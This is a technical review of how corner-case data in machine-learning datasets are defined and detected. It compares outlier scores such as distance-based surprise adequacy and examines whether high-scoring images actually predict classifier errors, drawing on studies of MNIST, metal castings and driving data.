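# Corner-case data in machine-learning datasets: finding and handling examples with high outlier scores

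## What counts as corner-case data

Corner-case data are inputs that a trained machine-learning model is likely to get wrong because they are unusual, defective or close to the boundary between two classes. Examples include a handwritten 7 with half its stroke missing and a photograph of a traffic sign with a branch in front of it. People who build or assess models look for these inputs because they can distort what a model learns in training and make its test accuracy hard to interpret. Being unusual, being defective and being close to a boundary are different properties, and researchers have based competing definitions on them.

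### Datasets, networks and scores

Most work on dataset quality concerns classifiers, which are programs that take an input, usually an image, and return one class from a fixed list. Developers split a labelled dataset into a training set, which they use to adjust the model until its outputs match the labels, and a test set, which they keep out of training and use to measure how often the model is right. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used throughout this literature, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels.

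A neural network does its classifying in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, small computing units that combine the numbers coming from the layer before, apply a fixed function and pass on the result. Training sets the strengths of the connections. In a network for photographs the early layers respond to edges and colours, the later ones to larger parts such as wheels or noses. Late in the network the image has become a fairly short list of numbers, called latent features or an embedding, and images with similar content tend to have similar lists. An activation trace is a close relative. Pick a set N of neurons, feed in an input x, and write down the neurons' outputs as a vector:

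α_N(x) = (a₁(x), a₂(x), …, a_|N|(x))

If N is the layer that holds the latent features, the trace and the features are the same thing.

Unlike a classifier, an autoencoder does not need labels for training. It is a network with a narrow middle. The first half compresses the image to a few numbers, the second half rebuilds the image from those numbers, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. Afterwards the developer can discard the second half and keep the numbers as latent features.

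An outlier score uses an example's features to measure how much the example differs from a reference dataset. A simple version is the distance from the example's features to those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. Data from the population the model was built for are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution (OOD), which is why many papers call the score an OOD score. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, notes that authors often use "anomaly", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, and that image classifiers often assign high confidence to their outputs on OOD data. For example, a digit classifier given the letter B can only output one of the ten digits, and it may well return 8 with a confidence near 100%.

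To judge an outlier score, researchers mix target examples with ordinary ones and compute the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary example. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not account for how rare the targets are. Even with an AUC of 0.99, a target mixed with 10,000 ordinary images will have, on average, about 100 of them ranked above it.

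### From software testing to neural networks

The term "corner case" comes from engineering. An edge case occurs when one operating parameter is at its minimum or maximum, and a corner case occurs when several are at once. For example, a loudspeaker may distort only at full volume, with full bass, in humid air. If a device has n parameters, each with a lowest and a highest setting, there are 2ⁿ corners, or 1,024 for ten parameters. Each setting may be within the specification, but the combination rarely occurs in use or testing.

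Taken literally, the idea does not work for images. The parameters of an MNIST image are its 784 pixel values, and the corners of that space are images in which every pixel is pure black or pure white. Nearly all of them look like static. A tester needs unusual images that the system could really encounter, which can't be derived from a list of parameters.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shifted the use of "corner case" towards erroneous behaviour. One of its motivating cases still fits the older sense because three conditions coincided: a Tesla on autopilot hit a trailer that was white, stood high off the road and had a bright sky behind it. The paper's main example does not fit that sense. Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The darker image is far from extreme, and only the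 network's output marks it as a corner case.

Pei and colleagues used two methods to find such inputs automatically. The first was to measure neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Ordinary code coverage was nearly worthless as a guide, because in most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the program code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The second method was to run several networks built for the same task on the same input, which removed the need for a human labeller. If one network steered left and the rest steered right, at least one had to be wrong. Their program then altered the input step by step to increase both disagreement and coverage. It found thousands of wrong behaviours in 15 networks trained on five datasets, and retraining on the generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

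In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied neuron coverage to driving networks and generated images with simulated rain, fog and changed lighting. They had no correct steering angle for each new image, so they relied on relations that should hold anyway. For example, changing an image's contrast should not change the steering angle.

Neuron coverage has since lost some of its standing. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) cites doubts about whether increasing it is a meaningful goal for test generation. The shift in vocabulary lasted longer. Houben and colleagues found "corner case" used for both rare combinations of input values and erroneous behaviour, and adopted the second sense for their own project. They added that a corner case arguably need not be rare, though rare inputs may well be challenging. Under their definition, whether an image is a corner case depends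 on the particular model.

### Four definitions and one pedestrian

Whether a single frame from a car's front camera is a corner case when a parked van hides half of a pedestrian depends on the definition used.

Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, define the corner-case set of a network DL as

{ x | DL(x + perturbation) ≠ label(x) }, with 0 < |perturbation| ≤ ε

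Here label(x) is the true class and ε is a small constant. The frame belongs to the set if the network returns the wrong class for it after a slight change to its pixels. How much of the person the van covers matters only if it affects how the network classifies the frame.

The formula lacks the words "for some" or "for every" in front of the perturbation, and the choice changes which images the set contains. With "for some", the set contains every image that the network would misclassify after at least one tiny change. Work on adversarial examples, images with alterations too small for a person to notice, has found such changes even for very accurate classifiers, so the set could include a large part of the dataset unless ε is very small. With "for every", the set contains only images that the network misclassifies whatever the small change, which excludes correctly classified images near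 a boundary. The paper's diagram shows misclassified points and boundary points together, which suits "for some".

In their 2021 experiments, they counted only the test images that the network misclassified as corner cases, on the ground that not all corner cases are detectable. This definition matches neither reading and is much narrower than the formula. It gives 83 corner cases among the 10,000 MNIST test images (99.17% accuracy) and 15 among 715 test photographs of metal castings (97.90% accuracy). They then examined how well surprise adequacy, a score that compares an input's activation trace with those of the training data, picks out these errors.

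Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) noted in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* that corner cases had no universally accepted definition. For driving, they defined one as a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern autonomous driving system cannot predict. All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the picture is unpredictable but irrelevant, as is a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car's path. Their proposed detector predicts the current video frame from the preceding ones and subtracts the prediction from the real frame. A separate network assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes, of which eight (people, riders and vehicles) count as relevant.

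By this standard, the pedestrian standing still behind the van is not a corner case, but becomes one by stepping out in front of the car. The definition needs video, because "cannot predict" has no obvious meaning for a collection of separate photographs. Houben and colleagues inaccurately paraphrase the definition as an object detector's failure to detect the relevant object, but a detector may detect the pedestrian in a frame that could not be predicted from earlier ones.

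Another definition works through the loss, the penalty that a training procedure assigns to a wrong output. An input x is a corner case if its expected loss, multiplied by a weight w for relevance, exceeds a threshold τ:

E[ w(x, y, c) · loss(ŷ, y) | x ] > τ

Here y is the true class, ŷ the prediction and c the context of the task, such as the distance to the object. As an invented example, suppose the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7 and an error has a loss of 1, so that the expected loss is 0.3. If the weight is 10 at five metres and 1 at eighty metres, the weighted losses are 3 and 0.3, and with τ = 1 only the nearby pedestrian is a corner case. This definition combines difficulty with importance and needs no label for the new image. However, the probabilities have to come from the model. If the network gives "no pedestrian" a probability of 0.99 and is wrong, the weighted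 loss at five metres is only 0.1, so the most dangerous kind of error falls below the threshold.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that relevance weights are ambiguous and that dependence on a specific model makes corner cases harder to identify. They also object to catalogues of difficult scenarios drawn up from human intuition. One such catalogue lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 driving systems of BMW and Daimler operate in nothing else. Their own definition leaves the model's output aside. A new image x with label y is a corner case if and only if

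P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

where P_D is the distribution of the training data. A semantic corner case is something new in one part of an otherwise familiar picture, such as an unknown animal on the road. A covariate corner case is a change to the whole picture, such as fog, while its contents stay familiar. The half-hidden pedestrian then qualifies only if the training set holds next to nothing like it, and ceases to qualify once developers add such images and train on them. A network can fail on half-hidden pedestrians every day without making them corner cases in this sense.

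Taken literally, the definition makes every new photograph a corner case, because no new photograph is identical to an old one and so each has probability zero under a finite collection of old ones. Applying the definition therefore requires choosing features and a way of estimating density, and both choices affect which images count as corner cases. Schmidt and colleagues took features from a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a class, that they had trained on the street scenes of Cityscapes. They averaged the features over each image and then either fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training images or measured the distance to the 50th-nearest training image.

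Both methods mostly did very well on covariate corner cases. They separated Cityscapes from an Indian driving dataset, a second dataset of ordinary driving, one of bad weather and darkness, and a rainy version of Cityscapes, with AUCs between 0.989 and 0.999. On a foggy version the AUC fell to about 0.85, and the false-positive rate was above 60% at a threshold that caught 95% of the target class. Semantic corner cases got only a visual check, on images with a frisbee and a bear. Two baselines averaged a network's own pixel-by-pixel uncertainty instead of estimating density. The AUCs were between 0.10 and 0.50 for one network and between 0.19 and 0.70 for the other. An AUC below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar images tended to get the lower uncertainty, so in this experiment the images that were unfamiliar to the dataset were not reliably the ones the model was uncertain about.

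The fog result led them to ask whether the images that their detector missed did any harm. They compared three densities of fog:

| Fog density | AUC of the detector | Segmentation quality, network P2F | Segmentation quality, network U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.678 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.872 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Quality is the mean overlap, in percent, between predicted and true regions. Fog that was easier to detect also lowered quality more. This is weak evidence that a high outlier score signals a high risk of error, because it rests on three data points, all from one kind of corruption and each averaged over a whole dataset. We can't tell from these averages whether the networks do worst on the highest-scoring images at a given fog density.

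The four definitions can give different results after small changes to the pedestrian example. In the table below, "securely" means that the output stays the same under any change up to ε, and the loss column uses the invented weights from above with the pedestrian at five metres.

| The half-hidden pedestrian | Wrong after a small change | Unpredictable and relevant | High weighted loss | Rare in training data |
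|---|---|---|---|---|
| stands still; the network misses the person with 55% confidence; many similar training images | yes | no | yes | no |
| stands still; the network misses the person with 99% confidence; many similar training images | yes | no | no | no |
| steps out without warning; the network securely and confidently recognises a person; many similar training images | no | yes | no | no |
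| sits still in a wheelchair; the network securely and confidently recognises a person; no wheelchairs in the training set | no | no | no | yes |

No row has four yeses, and only the first has two. A team looking for corner cases will therefore collect different images depending on which column it uses, and a detector that performs well on one column may be useless on another.

### Data, model and four kinds of problem example

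Distinguishing the properties of an image from those of a model removes part of the confusion. Blur, bad cropping and missing parts are present in the image before any model exists. Misclassification, nearness to a class boundary and high loss depend on a model, so retraining can change them even though the image stays the same. Rarity is a property of the data, but it describes the dataset more than the world. For example, low sun in the windscreen is common on the road but can be scarce in the recordings. Relevance depends on the application. An outlier score depends mainly on the data, but also on the network that supplies the features.

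A reviewer checking suspicious images needs a more practical way to sort them, based on what, if anything, is wrong with each one. Four kinds come up often, and a dataset of pedestrian photographs can illustrate them.

An off-topic example shows nothing that belongs in the dataset, such as a bare wall. No class on the list is correct for it, so any classifier output is wrong. An ambiguous example is one that competent people would label differently, such as a dark shape behind a hedge that might be a person or a post. A "wrong" decision here may only mean that the model's output matches another annotator's label. A label error is a clear image with the wrong label, such as an unmistakable pedestrian labeled as a cyclist. If the model returns "pedestrian", the test counts a correct answer as an error. The formula of Ouyang and colleagues avoids this problem in theory because it uses the true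 label, but an experiment has only the recorded label.

The wheelchair user is a rare valid example, which means it is correctly labelled and usable but of a kind that seldom occurs in the dataset. The model may get it right or wrong, and similar cases will occur once the system is in use.

Defective images fall into the same four kinds. A blurred traffic sign that people can still read is a valid example, perhaps a rare one. A sign so blurred that annotators disagree about it is ambiguous, and a grey smear with no sign in it is off-topic. The right category often depends on the intended domain, the range of inputs that the finished system has to handle. Cameras on moving cars produce blur, so a sign reader for cars should handle a fair amount of it, whereas a system that reads flatbed scans may never have to. Some images can't be categorized without a specific rule in the labelling instructions.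 For example, many detectors classify a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a delivery van as a pedestrian, and annotators need a rule for whether it counts as one.

### Ranking a dataset and cleaning the top

*A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance* (Ouyang, Echizen and Seo, 2023) turns these ideas into a procedure for developers. The developer computes an outlier score for every example from the latent features of an autoencoder, ranks the dataset by that score, treats the highest-scoring examples as corner cases, and cleans them.

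One paper shows images with high outlier scores from three datasets. The MNIST examples include incomplete digits, digits at odd angles, digits with extra marks, and shapes that resemble another digit. The examples from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, include cropped pictures of a cat, a horse and a car. Those from a German collection of traffic signs in 43 classes include dark, blurred and partly covered signs.

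The 2023 paper says high-scoring data are "assumed to be corner case data" with a high risk of wrong decision. For the term, it cites the 2021 paper, where corner cases were, in practice, the errors of a trained classifier. The 2023 experiments involve no classifier. They test how well the score separates a dataset from random noise or from images of another dataset. This tests whether the score detects unusual images, but the experiments do not count wrong decisions on the high-scoring ones. "Clean" is also ambiguous, since it could mean deleting, repairing or replacing an image. The score does not show why an image ranks high, so the bare wall and the wheelchair user can both appear at the top of the list.

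## Do high-scoring examples cause wrong decisions?

Ouyang and colleagues (2023) assumed that the images at the top of their ranking carry a high risk of a wrong decision, but gave no error rate for them. Others make similar assumptions. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argue that networks are likely to make more errors on unfamiliar inputs. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, expect unnoticed errors on inputs that the training data represent poorly. Some direct evidence links high scores to errors, but it comes from a different kind of score.

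An image can cause a wrong decision in two ways. The model may get that image wrong, or training on it may make the model worse at other images. The experiments on surprise adequacy and on OOD detection mostly concern errors on the unusual images themselves. They don't establish how training on such images affects the model, and a rare valid example may well help.

### From an unusual image to an accident

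The argument that outliers are dangerous has four steps. The image is unlike the training data, the model is less reliable on such images, its error reaches the system's output, and harm follows. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, provide a vocabulary for these steps. They work at Bosch and align their terms with ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise in road vehicles without any component being faulty. One of their examples is a stop sign of a design that the network has never seen:

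| Step | Term | The unfamiliar stop sign | How the chain can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the training data | safety concern | the training set contains no similar sign | the score may reflect a harmless difference, such as the background |
| Model less reliable | functional insufficiency | the network has not learned to recognise this design | the network may generalise and get it right |
| Error in the output | output insufficiency | the network misses the sign or returns another class | a second sensor may correct the error |
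| Harm | hazardous behaviour | the car does not stop | the wrong class may be a sign that also requires stopping |

The triggering condition is the event that activates the weakness, in this example the appearance of the sign in front of the car. A network can have a functional insufficiency for years without consequences if nothing triggers it.

Abrecht and colleagues qualify the second step. A network may correctly classify an image unlike any it has seen, but a steady supply of such images makes errors more likely. They add that not every rare case is difficult, and that some cases are inherently hard, such as a pedestrian who is almost completely hidden. Their paper covers networks that detect objects or classify pixels, not those that return one class for a whole image. The chain also applies to a digit classifier, but there the last step, the consequence of an error, depends entirely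 on what the digit is used for.

For one kind of input, the argument amounts to a product:

expected harm = frequency × P(wrong output | input) × P(hazard | wrong output) × severity

An outlier score can at most indicate how likely the network is to get an input wrong. High-scoring inputs are usually rare, which limits how many errors they cause in total. In an invented example, one traffic sign in 10,000 is badly blurred, and the network gets half of the blurred signs and 0.1% of the ordinary ones wrong. In a million signs, there are 100 blurred ones with 50 errors and 999,900 ordinary ones with about 1,000 errors. A blurred sign is 500 times as risky as an ordinary one, but the ordinary signs account for 95% of the errors. A team could therefore find that high-scoring images are risky but don't cause most of the errors.

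Finding a cluster of errors among the outliers also isn't enough to determine what to fix. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, different triggering conditions can lead to the same output insufficiency and need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because the sign's design is new or because someone has stuck an adversarial patch in the scene. More varied training images would address the new design, while a patch would need something like adversarial training.

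### Two crashes from 2016

Papers on corner cases often open with accidents, which makes the link between corner cases and accidents look well established. *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools for Corner Case Data Description and Detection* (2021), the journal version of the 2021 study by Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues, cites a Tesla that hit a white trailer under a bright sky and a Google self-driving car that hit a bus. The paper attributes both crashes to deep-learning systems that failed in rare conditions. Its sources for the crashes are news articles from 2016, and the Tesla article appeared while US regulators were still investigating.

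Investigators gave a different account of the Tesla crash. In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the Tesla driver, who relied too much on the automation. It also criticised a design that let him disengage from driving for long periods. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, had closed its investigation earlier that year without identifying a defect. It noted that carmakers had not designed the automatic emergency braking of that generation to handle crossing traffic reliably. The bright sky may still have contributed, but these findings also point to a situation that the system was only partly built to handle and a driver who failed to intervene when he should have.

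The Google crash fits the argument even less well. Google reported to the California Department of Motor Vehicles that the car was moving around sandbags at under 2 mph and that its test driver expected the approaching bus to slow down or stop. Kim and colleagues mention what appears to be the same crash, and say that the car wrongly predicted that another vehicle would yield. A bus coming up from behind in the same wide lane is an ordinary sight, so an outlier score for single images would probably have ranked that frame as normal. The mistake was about what the bus would do next, which is closer to Bolte and colleagues' definition of a corner case as something relevant that the system cannot predict.

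### How surprise adequacy works

Kim and colleagues introduced surprise adequacy as a way to choose test inputs. In the likelihood-based version, they estimate how densely the activation traces of the training data fill the region around the trace of a new input, and take the negative logarithm of that density. The distance-based version, DSA, works only for classifiers, and it is the one that matters for the 2021 study. For a new image x it takes four steps:

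1. Run the network on x and note the predicted class c and the activation trace α(x).
2. Among the training images that the network assigns to c, find the one whose trace is nearest to α(x). Call it x_a, and let dist_a = ‖α(x) − α(x_a)‖.
3. Starting from x_a, find the nearest training image of any other class. Call it x_b, and let dist_b = ‖α(x_a) − α(x_b)‖.
4. Compute DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b.

Suppose the network classifies an image as a 7. The nearest training 7 is at distance 2, and that training image is at distance 10 from the nearest 1, so the DSA is 2/10 = 0.2. A more unusual 7, at distance 8 from the same training image, has a DSA of 0.8. Dividing by the distance between classes matters because a distance of 8 is small if the classes are 100 apart but large if they are 10 apart.

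Kim and colleagues wanted test inputs that are surprising but not excessively so, because an image with an extremely high score may be irrelevant. Their example is a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs.

The 2021 study had another goal, to find the images the network gets wrong. *Improved Surprise Adequacy Tools* describes three modified versions of DSA. The table gives them descriptive names, but the paper numbers them 1 to 3.

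| Version | dist_a | dist_b |
|---|---|---|
| Original | from x to x_a, the nearest training image of its class | from x_a to the nearest training image of another class |
| Self-distance (1) | as in the original | from x itself to x_b, the nearest training image of another class |
| Class-centre (2) | from x to the centre of its class | from x to the centre of the class of x_b |
| Local-centre (3) | from x to the centre of a few neighbours of x_a | from x to the centre of a few neighbours of x_b |

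If a rare image in the test set, such as a misshapen 7, closely resembles one in the training set, dist_a is almost zero and the image counts as unsurprising under the original score. The class-centre version avoids this by averaging over the whole class, but it ignores that a class may be stretched out or much larger than its neighbour. The local-centre version is a compromise that averages over a small neighbourhood, for example 20 images.

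All three modifications measure dist_b from x, which changes what the score measures. For example, two training images of different classes are 10 apart. One new image lies between them, 5 from its own class and 5.5 from the other. A second new image is far from everything, 50 from its own class and 55 from the other. The original DSA gives the first image 0.5 and the second 5, but the self-distance version gives both 0.91. The self-distance version reflects how close an image is to one class relative to the other, but not how far it is from both. The modified versions are therefore closer to measures of ambiguity than to outlier scores in the usual sense, and a good result for them is more informative about images near a class boundary than about images unlike anything in the dataset.

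### The errors on digits and castings

The 2021 experiments counted only misclassified test images as corner cases, so saying that DSA detects corner cases means that it ranks misclassified images above correctly classified ones. The 2023 paper assumes that its own score does the same.

The 83 MNIST errors came from a five-layer convolutional network. The 15 errors on metal castings came from a smaller network trained on 6,633 photographs to tell defective castings from normal ones. The table gives the conference paper's AUCs for the last layer of each network. The right-hand column converts each AUC into the average number of correctly classified images that rank above an error.

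| Dataset and version | AUC | Correct images above an average error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 0.9759 | 239 of 9,917 |
| MNIST, local-centre | 0.9966 | 34 of 9,917 |
| Castings, original | 0.7990 | 141 of 700 |
| Castings, local-centre | 0.9908 | 6 of 700 |
| Castings, class-centre | 0.9952 | 3 of 700 |

This is a strong result on MNIST, since someone who reads down the local-centre ranking will meet most of the errors within the first few hundred images. The journal version adds a more intuitive check. The researchers measured the network's accuracy on the test images with the highest DSA scores. Accuracy on the first 100 was very low, and it rose towards 99.17% as they added lower-scoring images. The network made only 83 errors in total, so its accuracy on those first 100 could not have been below 17%. Even 50% accuracy on them would mean an error rate 60 times the test-set average.

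The paper also plots what it calls corner-case data coverage, the share of all errors with a DSA above a threshold. This share grows in proportion to the number of images inspected when they are picked at random, and it grew much faster when they were ranked by any version of DSA. The top-ranked MNIST images showed unusual writing, thick strokes, a strong slant or badly proportioned shapes. On CIFAR-10, with a network of six convolutional layers, the top-ranked images tended to be dark, and errors were again concentrated at the top of the ranking. The local-centre version of DSA also did best on four sets of adversarial MNIST images.

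The casting figures need more caution because they rest on 15 errors. If one of those errors moved from the top of the ranking to the middle, the AUC would change by about 0.033, more than seven times the difference between the local-centre and class-centre versions. That difference is too small to justify preferring either version. The gap between these two versions and the original is much larger, and probably real for that network.

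A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with the network's own confidence. The journal version compares the DSA versions with one another and with random selection, which is easy to beat. DSA worked better with later layers and best with the last one, where a classifier normally has one neuron per class, so the activation trace is close to the classifier's answer. An image between two classes produces two similar values there, which makes its DSA high and its confidence low.

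With two classes, the outlier score can carry almost the same information as the network's confidence. Suppose the castings network returns two probabilities that add up to one, say 0.6 for "defective" and 0.4 for "normal", so that the trace contains only one independent number. If the class centres lie near 0 and 1 and the score uses the predicted class, the class-centre version ranks images by how close this number is to 0.5, which is nearly the same as ranking them by low confidence. In that case, the best AUC in the table would show that the network's confidence is lower when it is wrong, which a developer could have found without computing any distances.

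### True class or predicted class

The result also depends on which class DSA uses for the test image. If DSA uses the true label, the score already includes part of the information that determines whether the model's decision is wrong, which is what the score is supposed to predict.

A 4 that the network misreads as a 9 might have a trace at distance 3 from the nearest training 9 and 5 from the nearest training 4. Under the self-distance version, its score is 3/5 = 0.6 with the predicted class and 5/3, or about 1.67, with the true class. Another 4, which the network reads correctly, might be at distance 3 from the nearest training 4 and 5 from the nearest training 9, so its score is 0.6 with either class. Using the predicted class gives both images the same score, as it should when the label is unknown. The misread image scores higher with the true class only because the calculation then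 includes the label. Such a score may be useful for finding label errors, but its AUC would not be evidence that surprise predicts mistakes.

Kim and colleagues define DSA with the predicted class. Weiss and colleagues do the same, and they tested their reimplementation and found it functionally equivalent to Kim and colleagues' original code. The journal version of the 2021 study is less clear, because it refers to an input "in the class" c_x and to the class to which x "belongs", which could mean the predicted or the true class. According to the paper, the released code builds on SADL, the name of Kim and colleagues' implementation. However, the paper's reference for SADL is to the Semantic Application Design Language, which has the same acronym and was probably cited by mistake.

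The text therefore doesn't settle whether the score uses the predicted class or the true class. The predicted class is more likely, partly because the implementation is derived from Kim and colleagues' code. If the score used the true class, dist_a for a misclassified casting would be the distance across the boundary to the nearest training image of the right class, and errors should be easy to pick out. The original version's AUC of 0.7990 would then be hard to explain. This is an inference from one number, though, so the code is worth checking before relying on the 0.9966.

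### What happens after retraining

Weiss and colleagues repeated part of Kim and colleagues' work on MNIST with a different network and different unusual images, some adversarial and some with realistic corruptions. They reproduced some of the original results, and their faster implementation cut computing time by up to 97%. They measured how well surprise adequacy separates altered images from normal ones, rather than how well it finds errors among ordinary test images, so their experiment is not a replication of the 2021 result.

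Surprise adequacy proved highly sensitive to the randomness in training. Two networks with the same design and similar accuracy can give noticeably different results because they start from different random weights and end up with different internal features. The choice of layer also matters. Weiss and colleagues cite a case from the original paper in which the AUC for unusual inputs was 0.99 with the best layer and 0.82 with another layer of the same model. The journal version of the 2021 study describes one trained network per dataset, so readers can't tell from it how much of the difference between the versions of DSA would remain after retraining.

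DSA is also sensitive to noise in the training data. It depends on single nearest neighbours, so one defective training image can make a similar test image look normal. The class-centre version was meant to address this weakness. Weiss and colleagues instead tried keeping only the least surprising training images of each class as reference points. This was one of several ways of using a smaller sample, which overall gave results comparable to the full calculation with less computation.

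Their review of the literature gives a mixed picture of how useful surprise adequacy is. In experiments, several papers used it as a baseline for choosing or ordering test inputs, and the newer methods outperformed it. These comparisons are somewhat biased against the older score, because people who propose a method usually publish when it beats the baseline. Two other papers came closer to the question of errors. One studied whether surprise values are related to correct answers in question answering, and the other used a variant to reduce labelling costs for an industrial driving system.

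Kim and colleagues' own main results concern adversarial examples, which are designed to make a network fail. A classifier they trained on surprise values distinguished adversarial images from genuine ones with an AUC of up to 1.00 on MNIST and 0.945 on CIFAR-10. This has some bearing on errors, but an attacker's changes may leave traces in the activations that a naturally odd digit does not have. It is therefore risky to infer from these results how well the score finds ordinary mistakes.

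### A perfect outlier detector still misses errors

The most direct challenge to the argument comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They study runtime monitors, programs that watch a network in use and reject inputs on which its output seems unsafe. Researchers often judge such monitors by how well they detect OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues think this is the wrong target. They define the scope of a model f as the inputs it gets right:

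D_f = { x | f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the true answer. An ideal monitor would reject everything outside D_f. An ideal OOD detector rejects everything outside the distribution of the training data, and these are different sets. Some unusual inputs lie within the scope of the model because it generalises to them, and rejecting them makes the system less available. Some ordinary inputs lie outside its scope, and accepting them makes the system less safe.

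The researchers measured how many of a network's errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used three image datasets as the normal data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They paired each with nine sets of unusual images. Three contained new classes, three contained the normal images after a change in brightness, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. The researchers could simulate a perfect detector because they knew which set each image came from.

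Even on new classes, where OOD detection should work best, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the 18 experiments (median recall was below 0.93). It missed more on the altered images and the adversarial attacks. Precision was always 1 for new classes, because a network cannot correctly predict a class that is not among its outputs. Precision was considerably lower on the other two types of data, because the networks still classified many of the altered images correctly. In one example with brighter images, accuracy dropped by about 13% but stayed above 80%.

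These recall figures depend on the mixture of images in the test. Suppose a network classifies 95% of 10,000 normal images correctly, and the tester adds 10,000 images of unknown classes. The network then makes 500 errors on normal images and 10,000 on unknown ones, and a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of all the errors. If the tester adds only 100 images of unknown classes, the same detector catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. Benchmarks tend to contain many more outliers than real datasets do, so a recall of 0.93 may overestimate recall in practice.

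The problem is extreme within a single dataset because researchers, including Guérin and colleagues, usually count the test split as in-distribution. A perfect OOD detector would therefore accept all 10,000 MNIST test images, including the 83 that the network in the 2021 study got wrong, so its recall for those errors would be zero. A score that separates digits from photographs or random noise may also rank unusual digits above normal ones, but that has to be tested separately. The 2023 paper measures only the first ability.

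Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, two that use the network's features and four that use its outputs. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were meant to catch errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images, was clearly the best at catching errors but not at catching OOD inputs. A team that picks its score from a table of OOD results may therefore choose the wrong one for catching errors. Most of these monitors need a rejection threshold, and the researchers used the one that gave the best balance of precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires knowing which inputs should be rejected, so the monitors could perform worse in use.

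The same paper supports the link between outliers and errors. A ResNet-34 network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In a two-dimensional map of the network's features for four classes, the correctly classified images formed compact clusters and the misclassified ones were often far outside them. Guérin and colleagues warn against trusting such maps, so they tested the idea by removing the misclassified training images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box. Its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its average precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding. The improvement is small but consistent across the 54 scenarios. It suggests that a network's errors tend to be outliers in its own feature space, even on data it was trained on.

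The 2025 fog experiment by Schmidt and colleagues showed a similar pattern at the level of whole datasets, where denser fog was both easier to detect and more harmful to segmentation. Together with the MNIST result, this makes it reasonable to expect more errors among unusual images than among typical ones. The size of the effect varies with the data, the model and the score, and Guérin and colleagues' results show that it cannot be inferred from an OOD benchmark.

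### Counting errors under the 2023 ranking

The good results for DSA may not hold for the score in the 2023 paper. DSA uses features from the classifier whose errors it is supposed to predict. That classifier was trained to separate the classes, and images that are hard for it to classify end up between them. The autoencoder behind the 2023 score was trained only to rebuild images. A thick, slanted 7 may be hard to rebuild but easy to classify, and the reverse may be true of a neat digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. The autoencoder's ranking also doesn't depend on the classifier, so it stays the same when a developer replaces a poor classifier with a good one, even though the errors change.

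Testing the assumption would take little work. A developer trains a classifier, ranks the test images by the autoencoder score and counts the errors among the top k of n images. Two numbers describe the result:

lift = (errors in the top k / k) ÷ (all errors / n)

coverage = errors in the top k / all errors

Lift is the error rate among the top-scoring images divided by the error rate among all images, and coverage is the share of all errors that a review of the top images would find. In an invented MNIST example, the 100 highest-scoring of the 10,000 test images contain 10 of the classifier's 83 errors. The lift is about 12, but the classifier labels the other 90 images correctly, and coverage is only about 12% because the remaining 73 errors are further down the list. Reporting only the lift would make the ranking look better at finding errors than it is.

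The developer should make the same count for a ranking by the classifier's own confidence, since an outlier score that finds no errors beyond those found by the confidence ranking is of little use for this purpose. It also helps to repeat the count with several classifiers trained from different random starting weights, because retraining can change which images a network gets wrong. An image that all of them misclassify is a better candidate for inspection than one that only one misclassifies, although the cause may be a wrong label.

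## Computing an outlier score for each example

To compute an outlier score, a developer has to choose the features, the reference set and the formula that compares the two. Ouyang and colleagues write the general form in their 2023 paper as

score(x) = SM( f(x), f(D_T) )

where f turns an image into features, D_T is the training set, and SM is the statistical measure that compares the two. Their main proposal is a new SM, called local conditional probability (LCP). A change in f or D_T can reorder the list just as much.

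### From images to activation traces

The developer first trains an autoencoder on the training images (for MNIST, it had five layers). For each image, the developer then records the activations in the last layer of the encoder, the half that compresses the image, and compares this activation trace with those of the training set.

Scoring raw pixels is simpler than scoring activation traces but works badly. If a handwritten 7 is shifted two pixels to the right, many of its 784 pixel values change a lot, although the digit is just as ordinary as before. Distances between long lists of numbers also tend to be similar, so they are much less useful for telling near examples from far ones. Activation traces are much shorter, which reduces this second problem.

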